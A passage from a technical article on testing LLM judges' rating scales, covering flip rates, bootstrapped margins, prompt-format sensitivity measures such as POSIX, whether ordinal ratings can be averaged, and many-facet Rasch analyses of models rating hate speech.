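$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the rating of text $i$ in one notation, $y_i$ is its rating in the other after translation, and $N$ is the number of texts. The fourth measure is the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings, which is 1 when the texts have the same order in both. The table shows all four measures for invented judges with a five-level scale.

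| What the new notation does | Flip rate | Absolute shift | Signed shift | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers every rating by one level | 100% | 1.00 | -1.00 | 1 |
| Lowers a quarter of the ratings by one level | 25% | 0.25 | -0.25 | Below 1 |
| Raises an eighth and lowers an eighth by one level | 25% | 0.25 | 0 | Below 1 |
| Lowers one rating in 20 by four levels | 5% | 0.20 | -0.20 | Below 1 |

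The flip rate counts a one-level change the same as a four-level change, so the last judge looks the most stable even though it sometimes changes a 5 to a 1. The absolute shift includes the size of each change, but a few large changes can produce the same value as many small ones. The full table of old and new ratings shows which of these occurred.

A nonzero signed shift means that ratings tend to be higher under one notation than the other, which matters for averages and pass marks. The shift can be zero even when many ratings change, as with the third judge. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings, so it is perfect for the first judge despite the shift. It also failed to detect the misread zero on signed scales.

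Random variation raises the flip rate and the absolute shift and lowers the rank correlation, so all three need a comparison with identical runs. The signed shift stays near zero when two runs differ only by noise, because random increases and decreases mostly cancel.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a designer has a judge rate 200 texts twice with the same prompt using digits and once with a version using letters. The two digit runs differ on 24 ratings (12%). The first digit run and the letter run differ on 54 (27%), so the excess disagreement is 15 percentage points.

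How precise is that figure? Treating the two rates as independent gives a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200} + \frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{200}} = 0.076$$

or plus or minus 7.6 points. But the rates are not independent, because they come from the same texts. A text that the judge finds hard to place between 3 and 4 is likely to flip in both comparisons. The comparisons also share the first run, so one odd rating in that run can count as a flip twice.

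Resampling by text, also called bootstrapping, takes this into account:

1. Draw 200 texts at random from the 200, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some texts appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all three ratings of each text together.
3. Compute the excess disagreement for this sample.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

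Suppose 18 texts flipped in both comparisons. Then 36 flipped only with letters and 6 only between identical runs, and resampling gives a margin of about 6.0 points instead of 7.6, which puts the excess between roughly 9 and 21 points. If the sample contains four answers to each of 50 questions, the designer should resample whole questions rather than individual answers, because answers to the same question tend to behave alike.

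Suppose the designer had decided beforehand to accept the notation if the whole interval lay below 5 points, reject it if the whole interval lay above 5, and rate more texts otherwise. Under that rule, the designer would reject this notation. The result shows that the ratings depend on the choice between digits and letters, but it doesn't show which version is better. Determining that requires human ratings or some other standard.

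It helps to check in advance whether the sample is large enough to pass the test. If both flip rates were 12%, the excess would be zero, but with 200 texts the margin would still be 6.4 points under the independence formula. The designer would need about 325 texts to bring the margin below 5 points. A small sample can easily produce a result of "no significant difference" between notations without showing that they agree.

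The 5-point margin is a choice and should depend on how much harm a wrong rating would do. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also uses fixed limits, requiring a prompt sensitivity coefficient of at most 0.10 and a reliability of at least 0.7. Gemini 2.5's sensitivity coefficient ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 on text tasks but was above 1.0 on every image task, so passing on one task is weak evidence of passing on another.

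### When flips change a ranking

The number of flips poorly predicts whether two systems will swap ranks. In these two invented cases, a judge rates 100 answers from each system on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Ratings that change | System A's average | System B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many flips | 60 of 200 | 4.20, then 3.90 | 3.80, then 3.50 |
| Few flips | 2 of 200 | 3.81, then 3.79 | 3.80, then 3.80 |

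In the first case, the ratings of 30 answers from each system drop by one level, and system A keeps its lead of 0.40. In the second case, only two ratings change, both for system A, and system B takes first place.

Close contests between systems are common. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini evaluated 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to separate strong systems from weak ones. But neighbouring systems typically differed by about as much, so *MÖVE* recommends reading its ranking as broad tiers.

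To check that a ranking of two systems holds under each notation, the designer should resample the gap between them under each one and see whether it stays on the same side of zero. If the gap changes sign across resamples even under the usual notation, there was no firm ranking for a change of notation to overturn.

### The spread over formats

The best-known measure of prompt sensitivity comes from tasks with correct answers. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the capitalisation, punctuation, spacing and numbering style of prompts. If $m(p)$ is the accuracy with format $p$, the spread is

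$$\max_p m(p) - \min_p m(p)$$

For LLaMA-2-13B, the spread reached 76 accuracy points on one task. This well-known figure was an extreme case even in 2023. With ten formats, the median spread across the models and numbers of examples tested was 7.5 points. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. All these models are long out of date.

The finding about comparisons between models remains the more useful warning. When one size of LLaMA-2 beat another by at least 2 points in one format, the other size won by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a significance test on one format would not have revealed the problem.

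Spread has two weaknesses for someone testing a judge. It tends to grow with the number of formats tested, as any gap between extremes does, and it misses changes that leave the accuracy the same. If a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right under each of two formats, but gets none wrong under both, 40 answers switch between right and wrong while the spread is zero.

Some reported sensitivity may come from how researchers score the answers. *JudgeSense* describes an argument that much of it arises when researchers rank answer options by probability or require an exact match with the expected text. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared these two methods on eight small open models. Exact matching of generated answers was always more sensitive to format. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 16 points with exact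 matching and 1.5 points with probability ranking. A test of a judge should therefore count replies the program could not read separately from replies with a different rating.

### POSIX

A model can also become less sure of an answer without changing it. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that includes such changes. It starts from $N$ versions $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of one prompt, all with the same intent, and the model's reply $y_j$ to each version. The sensitivity for this set is

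$$\psi = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} d_{ij}}{N(N-1)}, \qquad d_{ij} = \frac{\left|\ln P(y_j \mid x_i) - \ln P(y_j \mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

where $P(y_j \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y_j$ to version $x_i$, and $L_j$ is the number of tokens in that reply. Each $d_{ij}$ measures how much more or less likely the reply to one version would be under another, and $\psi$ is the average of these differences. Dividing by $L_j$ keeps long replies from dominating. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all the sets of prompts in a dataset, and it is zero if no reply changes its probability.

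Two invented judges, each with two versions of a prompt and a one-token reply, show how the index behaves.

| | Probability of "4" | Probability of "5" | Replies | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.60, then 0.40 | 0.30, then 0.50 | 4, then 5 | 0.46 |
| Second judge | 0.90, then 0.50 | 0.05, then 0.40 | 4, then 4 | 0.59 |

For the first judge, $\psi$ is the average of $|\ln(0.40/0.60)| = 0.41$ and $|\ln(0.30/0.50)| = 0.51$. The second judge's $\psi$ is higher, even though its reply never changed, because its confidence in that reply fell further. POSIX is therefore useful as an early warning, but it cannot replace the flip rate when only the final ratings matter.

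The index also does not account for the order of score levels, so a move from 4 to 5 can count as much as a move from 4 to 1. It needs adjusting when the notation changes, because the reply "4" has a probability near zero under a prompt that asks for letters. This would make $\psi$ very large even if the judge always chose the equivalent letter. The designer must translate each reply into the other prompt's notation before looking up its probability, and the lookup is possible only if the provider reveals token probabilities.

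Chatterjee and colleagues applied POSIX to eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all now old. On multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt template had the largest effect for every model. Llama 3 8B had an index of 1.11 for templates and 0.11 for paraphrases. An index of 1.11 means that the probability of a reply typically changed by a factor of three per token. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had a larger effect than templates or spelling errors for six of the eight models. A test that includes only one kind of change can therefore miss the kind with the largest effect.

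### What reduces sensitivity

The most useful recent evidence suggests that formatting affects accuracy less often when the prompt contains detailed instructions. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) reports a test in which two GPT 5.4 models and two Qwen 3.5 models classified messages from economics experiments, in about 703,000 requests. Some prompts had a one-line description of the categories, while others had the full codebook, meaning the instructions originally written for human annotators. Changing the formatting, for example from bullet points to plain paragraphs, significantly changed accuracy in 12 of 48 comparisons with the short descriptions and in 2 of 48 with the full codebook.

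The codebook also made the classifications much better on the harder tasks. On one task about strategic reasoning, it raised GPT 5.4's accuracy from 47% to 81%. Writing complete definitions for the score levels is therefore a sensible first step before testing notation.

These results do not show that individual classifications stayed the same. Çelebi and Penczynski used McNemar's test, which counts the texts that were right only with the first prompt ($b$) and those that were right only with the second ($c$), and computes

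$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

If 60 texts go from right to wrong and another 60 from wrong to right, a test for a change in accuracy gives zero, although 120 labels have changed. That test is appropriate for someone who cares about overall accuracy, but anyone making a decision about each text also needs the flip rate, which is the share of labels that changed.

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several technical remedies on 52 tasks, with mixed results. The most successful was batch calibration, which subtracts from each answer option its average log probability over a batch of texts, so an option the model favours for every text loses its advantage. It significantly reduced the spread for six of the eight models. But it also penalises options that really are more common, and when 90% of the texts belonged to one class, it did worse than ordinary prompting with two examples. Additional training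 on varied formats raised accuracy but significantly reduced the spread for only one model.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared training methods designed to make models less sensitive to changes in the prompt. With every method, the gap between the best and worst prompt remained at 40% to 57% of performance. The simplest method, using one template per batch of training examples, mostly did as well as the specialised ones. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models are probably less sensitive. In the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, the average spread across ten tasks was 16 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 3 points for GPT-4.1. But on individual tasks, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 could have spreads of 8 to 10 points.

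### Checking that the judge responds to meaning

A judge can give the same answer every time and still be unreliable. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a statistical table of 127 genes and asked for the 20 most promising. She ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0, and each model's lists hardly varied between runs. She then compared the lists from two wordings of the request.

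| Model | Genes shared by the two lists of 20 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 |

One wording asked the model to use both the size of each gene's effect and its statistical significance, while the other told it to rank mainly by size and use significance only to break ties. It was therefore reasonable for Gemini 3 to change its list, even though the change makes it look extremely sensitive to wording. No number of identical runs would have revealed this change. Claude's identical lists are more worrying, because the instructions differed. In another ranking task, Claude listed 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

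A stability test also needs to include changes that must alter the answer. Without them, a judge that rates every text "good" would pass. It would write 4 on the usual scale, B with letter grades and 2 on a reversed scale, so it would show no flips or shifts in any notation.

The check uses small edits with a known effect.

| Edit | Required change |
|---|---|
| "The film is not worth seeing" loses the word "not" | The sentiment rating rises |
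| A correct answer gets a wrong date | The accuracy rating falls |
| The criterion "must not mention prices" loses the word "not" | Answers that mention prices now pass, and those that don't now fail |

The first two edits change the text and the third changes the instructions. A judge could respond to one kind of edit and not the other, so the check should include both. Each text's initial rating should also leave room for it to change, because a rating of 5 can't rise.

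Other parts of the prompt can make a model miss the edit. In the programming experiment from the first section, Ismailov and Asanova also replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral placeholder. After a key word was changed, the typical share of programs that still passed the original problem's tests was 46% with the old name and 34% with the placeholder. The old name evidently led models back to the familiar solution. An old scored example in a rating prompt could have the same effect, so the designer should decide whether to update it or keep it as a harder test.

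Ismailov and Asanova also acknowledge that some of their altered problems may still have been compatible with the original tests, so leaving the program unchanged was not a mistake in those cases. A person should therefore confirm what change each edit requires before the judge sees it.

The designer then counts how often the rating moves in the required direction. If 12% of ratings change between identical runs, about 6% will move the right way by chance, or three out of 50 edits. A judge that gets 44 of the 50 right is clearly responding to the meaning. The six failures are worth reading one by one, since they may all involve the same word or criterion.

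## Checking whether the ratings are ordinal and can be averaged

If a judge's ratings rise when a text gets better and fall when it gets worse, the ratings can be used to sort texts from worse to better. Most people who collect ratings also average them, for example to compare two AI systems, and averaging requires more than ratings in the correct order. The table separates three claims someone might make about a set of ratings.

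| Claim | How it can fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Higher ratings mean more of the quality | Texts rated 4 are no better than texts rated 3 | Group the texts by rating and compare the groups on an independent measure, such as the average of several human ratings |
| Each level marks a distinct range of the quality | As texts improve, the judge goes from 2 to 4 and hardly ever settles on 3 | Fit a rating model and check that its thresholds are in order |
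| The steps between levels are equal | Going from 4 to 5 takes far more improvement than going from 3 to 4 | Compare the ratings with something that has a unit, such as a count of errors |

To test whether the steps on a rating scale are equal, a designer could add up to eight factual errors to copies of some accurate summaries. If the average accuracy rating falls from 5 to 4 after one error but takes four more to fall to 3, the steps are not equal when measured in errors. This test works only if the number of errors is a fair measure of accuracy, which it may not be, because some errors are much worse than others. Many qualities, such as how engaging a conversation is, can't be counted this way, so equal steps usually remain an assumption.

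### Why averages need equal steps

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how far the numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, any change that keeps the order is allowed. His example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means only that a mineral is harder. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the only changes allowed are multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, as in the conversion to Fahrenheit. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarises the rule Stevens drew from this, which is that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same under every allowed change.

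The mean breaks this rule on an ordinal scale. Suppose a judge rates four answers from each of two systems on a scale from 1 to 5, and the analyst then changes the label of the top level from 5 to 10.

| System | Ratings | Mean with 5 as the top level | Mean with 10 as the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 5 | 2.75 | 4.0 |

The relabelling happens after the judge has finished, because a new number in the prompt could change the ratings. If a 5 means only "better than a 4", replacing it with a 10 preserves the same information, yet system B now has the higher mean. The two means depend on different assumptions about how much better the top level is, and the ratings don't show which assumption is right.

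System A has the higher median in both versions, 3 against 2. As Stevens pointed out, the middle case stays in the middle under any relabelling that keeps the order. The share of texts at or above a given level also stays the same under such relabelling. But a system could improve nearly half of its answers from 3 to 5 without changing its median, and if a judge rates most answers 4, almost every system will have a median of 4.

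Stevens thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly, researchers should not average them. He still allowed a "pragmatic sanction" for doing so because the results were often fruitful, but he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between scale points are unequal.

### When no relabelling can reverse the result

Some comparisons come out the same way whatever numbers the levels have. To see when, let $F(k)$ be the share of a system's texts rated $k$ or lower, and let $v_k$ be the number attached to level $k$ on a scale with $K$ levels. Each text starts with the top number and loses every step above its own level, so

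$$\text{mean} = v_K - \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(v_{k+1}-v_k)\,F(k)$$

The difference between two systems is therefore

$$\text{mean}_A - \text{mean}_B = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(v_{k+1}-v_k)\,\bigl(F_B(k)-F_A(k)\bigr)$$

Every step $v_{k+1}-v_k$ is positive, so if $F_A$ is never above $F_B$, no term in the sum is negative and no relabelling can put system B ahead. This condition is called stochastic dominance. If the two cumulative distributions cross, the sum has both positive and negative terms, and either system can be ahead, depending on which step is made large enough.

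The distributions cross in the example above. The share of answers rated 2 or below is 0% for system A and 75% for system B, but the share rated 3 or below is 100% for A and still 75% for B. By the formula, B has the higher average once the distance from 3 to 5 is more than three times the distance from 2 to 3.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, illustrate the condition with two invented surveys, in which 100 Marines and 100 college students state how often they feel sad. The table gives the percentage of each group at or below each answer. (The fifth answer, "always", brings every row to 100%.)

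| Survey and group | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, Marines | 30 | 55 | 75 | 90 |
| First survey, students | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Second survey, Marines | 40 | 55 | 60 | 70 |
| Second survey, students | 5 | 17 | 36 | 80 |

With the answers numbered from 1 to 5, the students have a higher average sadness than the Marines in both surveys, 3.0 against 2.5 in the first and 3.62 against 2.75 in the second. Changing the numbers while keeping the answers in order cannot reverse this in the first survey, but it can in the second, where the distributions cross at "often" because more Marines than students are always sad.

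Even when the distributions cross, a reversal may be implausible. In the second survey, if the other steps are equal, the students lose their lead only when the step from "often" to "always" is more than 9.7 times as large as each other step. Few people would accept such a scale. A designer whose distributions cross should do the same calculation and decide whether the required steps are believable.

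For the second survey, Schnuerch and colleagues object instead that an average hides the 30% of Marines who are always sad. A rank-based test, the usual alternative for ordinal data, has the same problem because it also reduces each group to a central tendency. Averages can hide similar differences between AI systems. If one system gives many excellent and many terrible answers while another gives consistently mediocre ones, the better choice depends on how much harm a terrible answer does.

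In a small sample, two distributions can cross by chance. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore compare how well the data support four possibilities: identical distributions, a constant shift, stochastic dominance, and a more complex difference.

### The dispute over averaging ordinal data

Researchers often average ordinal ratings. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles mentioning "Likert", the name of an agreement scale, in three psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the numbers as if they had equal steps. (*Ordinal Models*, a set of workshop notes, gives the number of articles as 68.) Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can lead researchers to find differences that don't exist, miss real ones, or reverse the order of two groups.

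For example, suppose the quality of each system's answers follows a normal curve, and the judge's rating rises one level at qualities of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which are equally spaced.

| System | Average quality | Standard deviation of quality | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
| D | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.97 |
| E | 4.8 | 2.0 | 4.13 |

Systems C and D are equally good on average, but their average ratings differ by half a level. Ratings can't go above 5, so system D gets no extra credit for its best answers, while its poor answers lower its average. System E is better on average than system C but has a lower average rating. Equal steps between levels are therefore not quite enough to justify averaging the ratings, because the top and bottom levels have no outer limit.

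According to Liddell and Kruschke, there is no sure way to detect these errors while treating the ratings as equally spaced numbers. They recommend an ordered-probit model, which assumes that the ratings reflect an underlying normal distribution and estimates its average, its spread and the thresholds between rating levels. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on such models in R.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that even this is not enough to rank two groups by their average happiness. The normal curve is an assumption, and unless the two groups have exactly the same spread, transforming the happiness scale can reverse the ranking. In the example, system E beats system C on average quality but also gives many more poor answers. Stretching the bad end of the quality scale enough will put system C ahead again, and the ratings would fit the stretched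 scale just as well.

In a presentation, Bond and Lang add that stochastic dominance in the observed levels doesn't determine which underlying average is higher either. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and each of five levels covers 20 points. One system gives two answers with qualities of 41 and 61, which are rated 3 and 4. Another gives two answers with a quality of 59, which are both rated 3. The first system dominates in the ratings, but its average quality is 51 and the other's is 59. Dominance guarantees a higher average of the level numbers, but not a higher average quality, because answers at the same level can differ in quality.

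Schnuerch and colleagues name Norman (2010) among those who defend using ordinary statistics on numerical ratings. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* argues that Bond and Lang's case relies on assumptions we have good reasons to reject. The title of *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020) suggests that the practical question is how much these possible reversals matter.

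Bond and Lang show only that a reversal is possible, not that it is likely. If nearly every plausible spacing of the scale gives the same winner, comparing averages is adequate. But equal spacing is harder to assume for an LLM judge than for a human rater, because LLM judges often bunch their ratings and avoid the ends of the scale.

A designer comparing two systems can report the share of answers at each level alongside the averages. If one system has at least as large a share of answers at or above every level as the other, its average will be at least as high however the levels are spaced. If neither system does, the order of the averages can depend on the spacing. It is then usually easier to defend a comparison based on the share of answers above a pass mark, or the share rated low enough to cause harm, than one based on averages.

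### The many-facet Rasch model

Whether each level marks a distinct range is easier to test, given enough ratings. The many-facet Rasch model explains each rating by four things: the text, the question the rater answers about it, the rater, and the levels of the scale. It compares each level with the one below:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

$P_k$ is the probability that the rater chooses level $k$. The other symbols are as follows.

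- $\theta$ is the amount of the quality in the text.
- $\delta$ is the difficulty of the question. For a hateful comment, "Does it call for killing?" is more difficult than "Is it disrespectful?", because fewer comments get a high rating on it.
- $\alpha$ is the severity of the rater. Raising it by 1 multiplies the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring levels by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.
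- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for level $k$. When $\theta - \delta - \alpha$ equals $\tau_k$, the rater is equally likely to choose level $k$ and the level below.

For a three-level scale with $\theta - \delta - \alpha = 0$, setting the lowest level's weight to 1 gives the middle level a weight of $e^{-\tau_1}$ and the highest a weight of $e^{-\tau_1-\tau_2}$. With thresholds $\tau_1 = -1$ and $\tau_2 = 1$, the weights are 1, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities in the first row.

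| Thresholds | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 and 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 1 and -1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

In the first row, the middle level is the most likely for every text with $\theta - \delta - \alpha$ between -1 and 1. In the second row, it is never the most likely, because it is more likely than the lowest level only when $\theta - \delta - \alpha$ is above 1, and more likely than the highest level only when $\theta - \delta - \alpha$ is below -1. Researchers call thresholds like those in the second row disordered.

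In this model, the average rating always rises with the quality of the text, even when the thresholds are disordered, as in the second case. But the middle level then doesn't mark a range of its own, much as several of Tabach's intensity words didn't mark amounts of their own. The common remedy is to merge the middle level with a neighbouring one.

In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) apply the model to LLM judges and point out that the thresholds don't have to be equally spaced. A designer could check whether the estimated thresholds are equally spaced, but only on the model's log-odds scale, and Bond and Lang's objection applies to that scale too.

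Fitting the model takes more data than most rating projects collect. With only one rating per text, a high rating could be due to either a good text or a lenient judge. Each text therefore needs several ratings, from different judges or on different questions, and the judges need to rate some of the same texts. Estimating the thresholds around a level also requires enough ratings at that level, and there may be too few if the ratings bunch at other levels.

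### Nine models and a hate speech questionnaire

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used this model to compare language models with people. Its data came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. The raters answered ten questions that run from mild to extreme. These ask about the comment's sentiment and respect, and whether it insults, humiliates or dehumanises a group, presents the group as inferior, attacks or defends the group, calls for violence or mass killing, or is hate speech. The hate speech question has the answers yes, no and unclear, and the other nine have five levels.

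Five of the nine models were open-weight (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5), and the other four were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt contained all ten questions with lettered answers, for example from "A. Strongly disagree" to "E. Strongly agree". The models rated up to 5,990 comments once each. The table shows whether the five levels worked in order.

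| Subject of the question | Thresholds for the models |
|---|---|
| Sentiment, respect, humiliation, attacking or defending | All in order |
| Insult, inferior status | One step out of order |
| Dehumanisation, violence, mass killing | No overall order |

The content of the questions is a likely reason for this pattern. A comment usually either calls for violence or doesn't, so "neither disagree nor agree" rarely applies. People had similar trouble with the extreme questions, and the researchers who built the human scale had already merged the five levels into two for dehumanisation, violence and mass killing. The direction of the letters doesn't explain the pattern, because "A" is the hateful end for sentiment and respect but the harmless end for humiliation, and all three scales worked.

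Checking agreement between the models would not have revealed the problem, because judges can agree closely even when they all leave the middle levels almost unused. On violence, the models' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Sachdeva and Boudol estimated these thresholds for all nine models together, so a designer who plans to use one of the models still has to check how that model uses the levels.

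They next placed the models on the scale derived from the human ratings, using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. All nine models had a lower severity than the median person, meaning that they called comments hateful more readily. Severities ranged from -0.18 for GPT-5.4 to -1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring levels were therefore about three times GPT-5.4's ($e^{1.09} = 2.97$). Across a larger set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to call comments hateful less readily, with a correlation of 0.52.

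A single severity value for each model hides large differences between questions. The models were especially likely to apply the overall label "hate speech", but they gave lower ratings than their general severity would predict on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and mass killing. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the local language. About 65% of people rated it as dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. In another comment, about violence against disabled people, around 88% of each group identified a call for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models identified a call for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models interpret the severe questions more literally than people do.

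Despite these differences, a scale built only from the models' ratings put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Either scale could be used to sort comments from least to most hateful, but the two would give different counts of how many comments call for violence.

The order of the questions also affected the ratings. When the prompt started with mass killing and put sentiment much later, most models rated text as less hateful. The change was significant for the four models with the lowest capability scores. The largest effect was on GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring levels fell by nearly half. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the new version also dropped an example from the question about dehumanisation. The reordering was only partial, since the questions about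 attacking and hate speech stayed at the end in both versions.

The models' severity also depended on which group a comment targeted. Relative to the human scale, all nine rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than expected. These differences could come from the human raters as much as from the models. Either way, they make average hatefulness harder to compare between groups, because the same level may not stand for the same amount of hatefulness in each.

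These results come from one questionnaire and mostly English comments. They show that rating levels can work for some questions and fail for others in the same prompt, but not how often this happens with scales for helpfulness or writing quality.

### Three, five and seven levels

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, a study from February 2026, used a different rating model to ask how precisely a judge can place texts. The seven judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old. Each judge rated every text with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. In the graded response model, the probability of a rating of at least $k$ under version $p$ is

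$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_p(\theta - b_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta$ is again the quality of the text, $b_{pk}$ is the threshold for reaching level $k$, and $a_p$ determines how sharply the ratings change as the quality passes a threshold.

The model forces the thresholds into ascending order, so their order can't reveal a disordered scale. An unused level appears instead as a narrow gap between thresholds, so a designer should check the gaps. With three levels, $a_p = 1$ and $\theta = 0$, thresholds of -1 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27. Thresholds of -0.2 and 0.2 give 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, so the middle level is seldom used.

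The study measures reliability as the share of variance in the estimated qualities that isn't due to uncertainty:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between texts}}{\text{variance between texts} + \text{average uncertainty}}$$

When $\rho$ is 0.8, a fifth of the total is uncertainty. The researchers tested three scale lengths on a benchmark of conversations. The table gives the average $\rho$ of the seven judges, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

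| Criterion | 3 levels | 5 levels | 7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.78 (0.57 to 0.87) | 0.93 (0.91 to 0.95) | 0.90 (0.81 to 0.95) |
| Coherence | 0.83 (0.79 to 0.86) | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.95) | 0.94 (0.87 to 0.97) |
| Engagingness | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) | 0.93 (0.91 to 0.94) | 0.94 (0.92 to 0.96) |

The study describes the gain from three to five levels as modest, but it seems worthwhile because the share of uncertainty fell from about 20% to about 7%. Going from five to seven levels changed little on average and made some judges worse. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, fell from 0.94 to 0.81 on naturalness.

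Adding levels to the rating scale did not consistently make the judges less sensitive to prompt wording. On coherence, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a sensitivity coefficient of 0.27 with three levels, 0.20 with five and 0.49 with seven (lower is better).

The values of $\rho$ are probably too high. The model treats the four ratings of a text as separate pieces of evidence about its quality, but the prompts are almost identical. If a judge misunderstands a conversation under one prompt, it will probably misunderstand it under all four. The ratings will then agree because they share an error, but the model will treat their agreement as precision.

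### Regular ratings of the wrong quality

A judge could pass every test of regular use of the scale and still measure something other than what it is meant to. For example, a judge meant to rate helpfulness might only count words, giving a 1 below 50 words, a 2 below 100 and so on. Its levels would mark distinct ranges of length in perfect order, its ratings would never change between runs, and its reliability would be close to 1. Its steps might even be equal in word count.

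The example is exaggerated, but judges do respond to length. In an analysis of MT-Bench that included a GPT-4 judge, Katoch and colleagues estimated that longer answers had an advantage regardless of content. They accept that correcting for known biases such as this doesn't show what the corrected score measures, and that nobody has yet checked this at scale for LLM judges.

The study with the three scale lengths contains a more realistic case. When its judges rated edited and generated images, their reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, among the highest in the study. But the correlation between their ratings and human ratings was close to zero, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 on the text tasks. Every judge's estimates of quality rose with the human ratings for the coherence of summaries, but for the visual quality of edited images, the estimates levelled off or fell as the human ratings rose.

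The researchers interpret the first pattern as a difference in scale and the second as a sign that judges and people were rating different things. The image results come from a single rating method, so they may not apply to images in general. They still show that ratings can be highly reliable without meeting the most basic requirement, that a higher rating means more of the quality.

Agreement between several judges has the same weakness. Sachdeva and Boudol's nine models agreed with each other more on whether a comment is hate speech than on almost any other question, with an alpha of 0.861. Yet their average agreement with the typical human answer was lower on this question than on any of the other nine. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training leads the models to apply the label whenever negative language appears near a mention of an identity group. If so, adding models with similar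 training would make the average rating steadier without bringing it closer to what people mean by hate speech.

The Rasch model is still useful here because it can show where judges and people disagree. But this requires human ratings or another outside standard that measures the right thing. Human ratings may not, because people can also be influenced by length or by an author's confident tone.

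Editing the answers can supply some of the missing evidence. The designer should check that the rating responds to changes in the named quality and not to other changes. To test a judge of accuracy, the designer could add a false date to 50 answers and, separately, two harmless sentences to the same 50. If the false date lowers the average rating by 0.1 and the harmless sentences raise it by 0.4, then even if the judge's numbers are regular, it is rating length more than accuracy.

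## Correcting and combining ratings

Corrections can help when a judge responds to the right quality but hides small differences, overuses certain numbers, or rates too high or too low. Each correction addresses only some of these errors. For example, averaging over both scale directions mainly protects against choosing the worse direction. If a judge is rating length instead of accuracy, no correction will make its ratings measure accuracy.

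### Using the whole distribution over score levels

Suppose a judge gives two answers the following probabilities on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean | Probability of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 3.95 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 4.40 | 0.95 |

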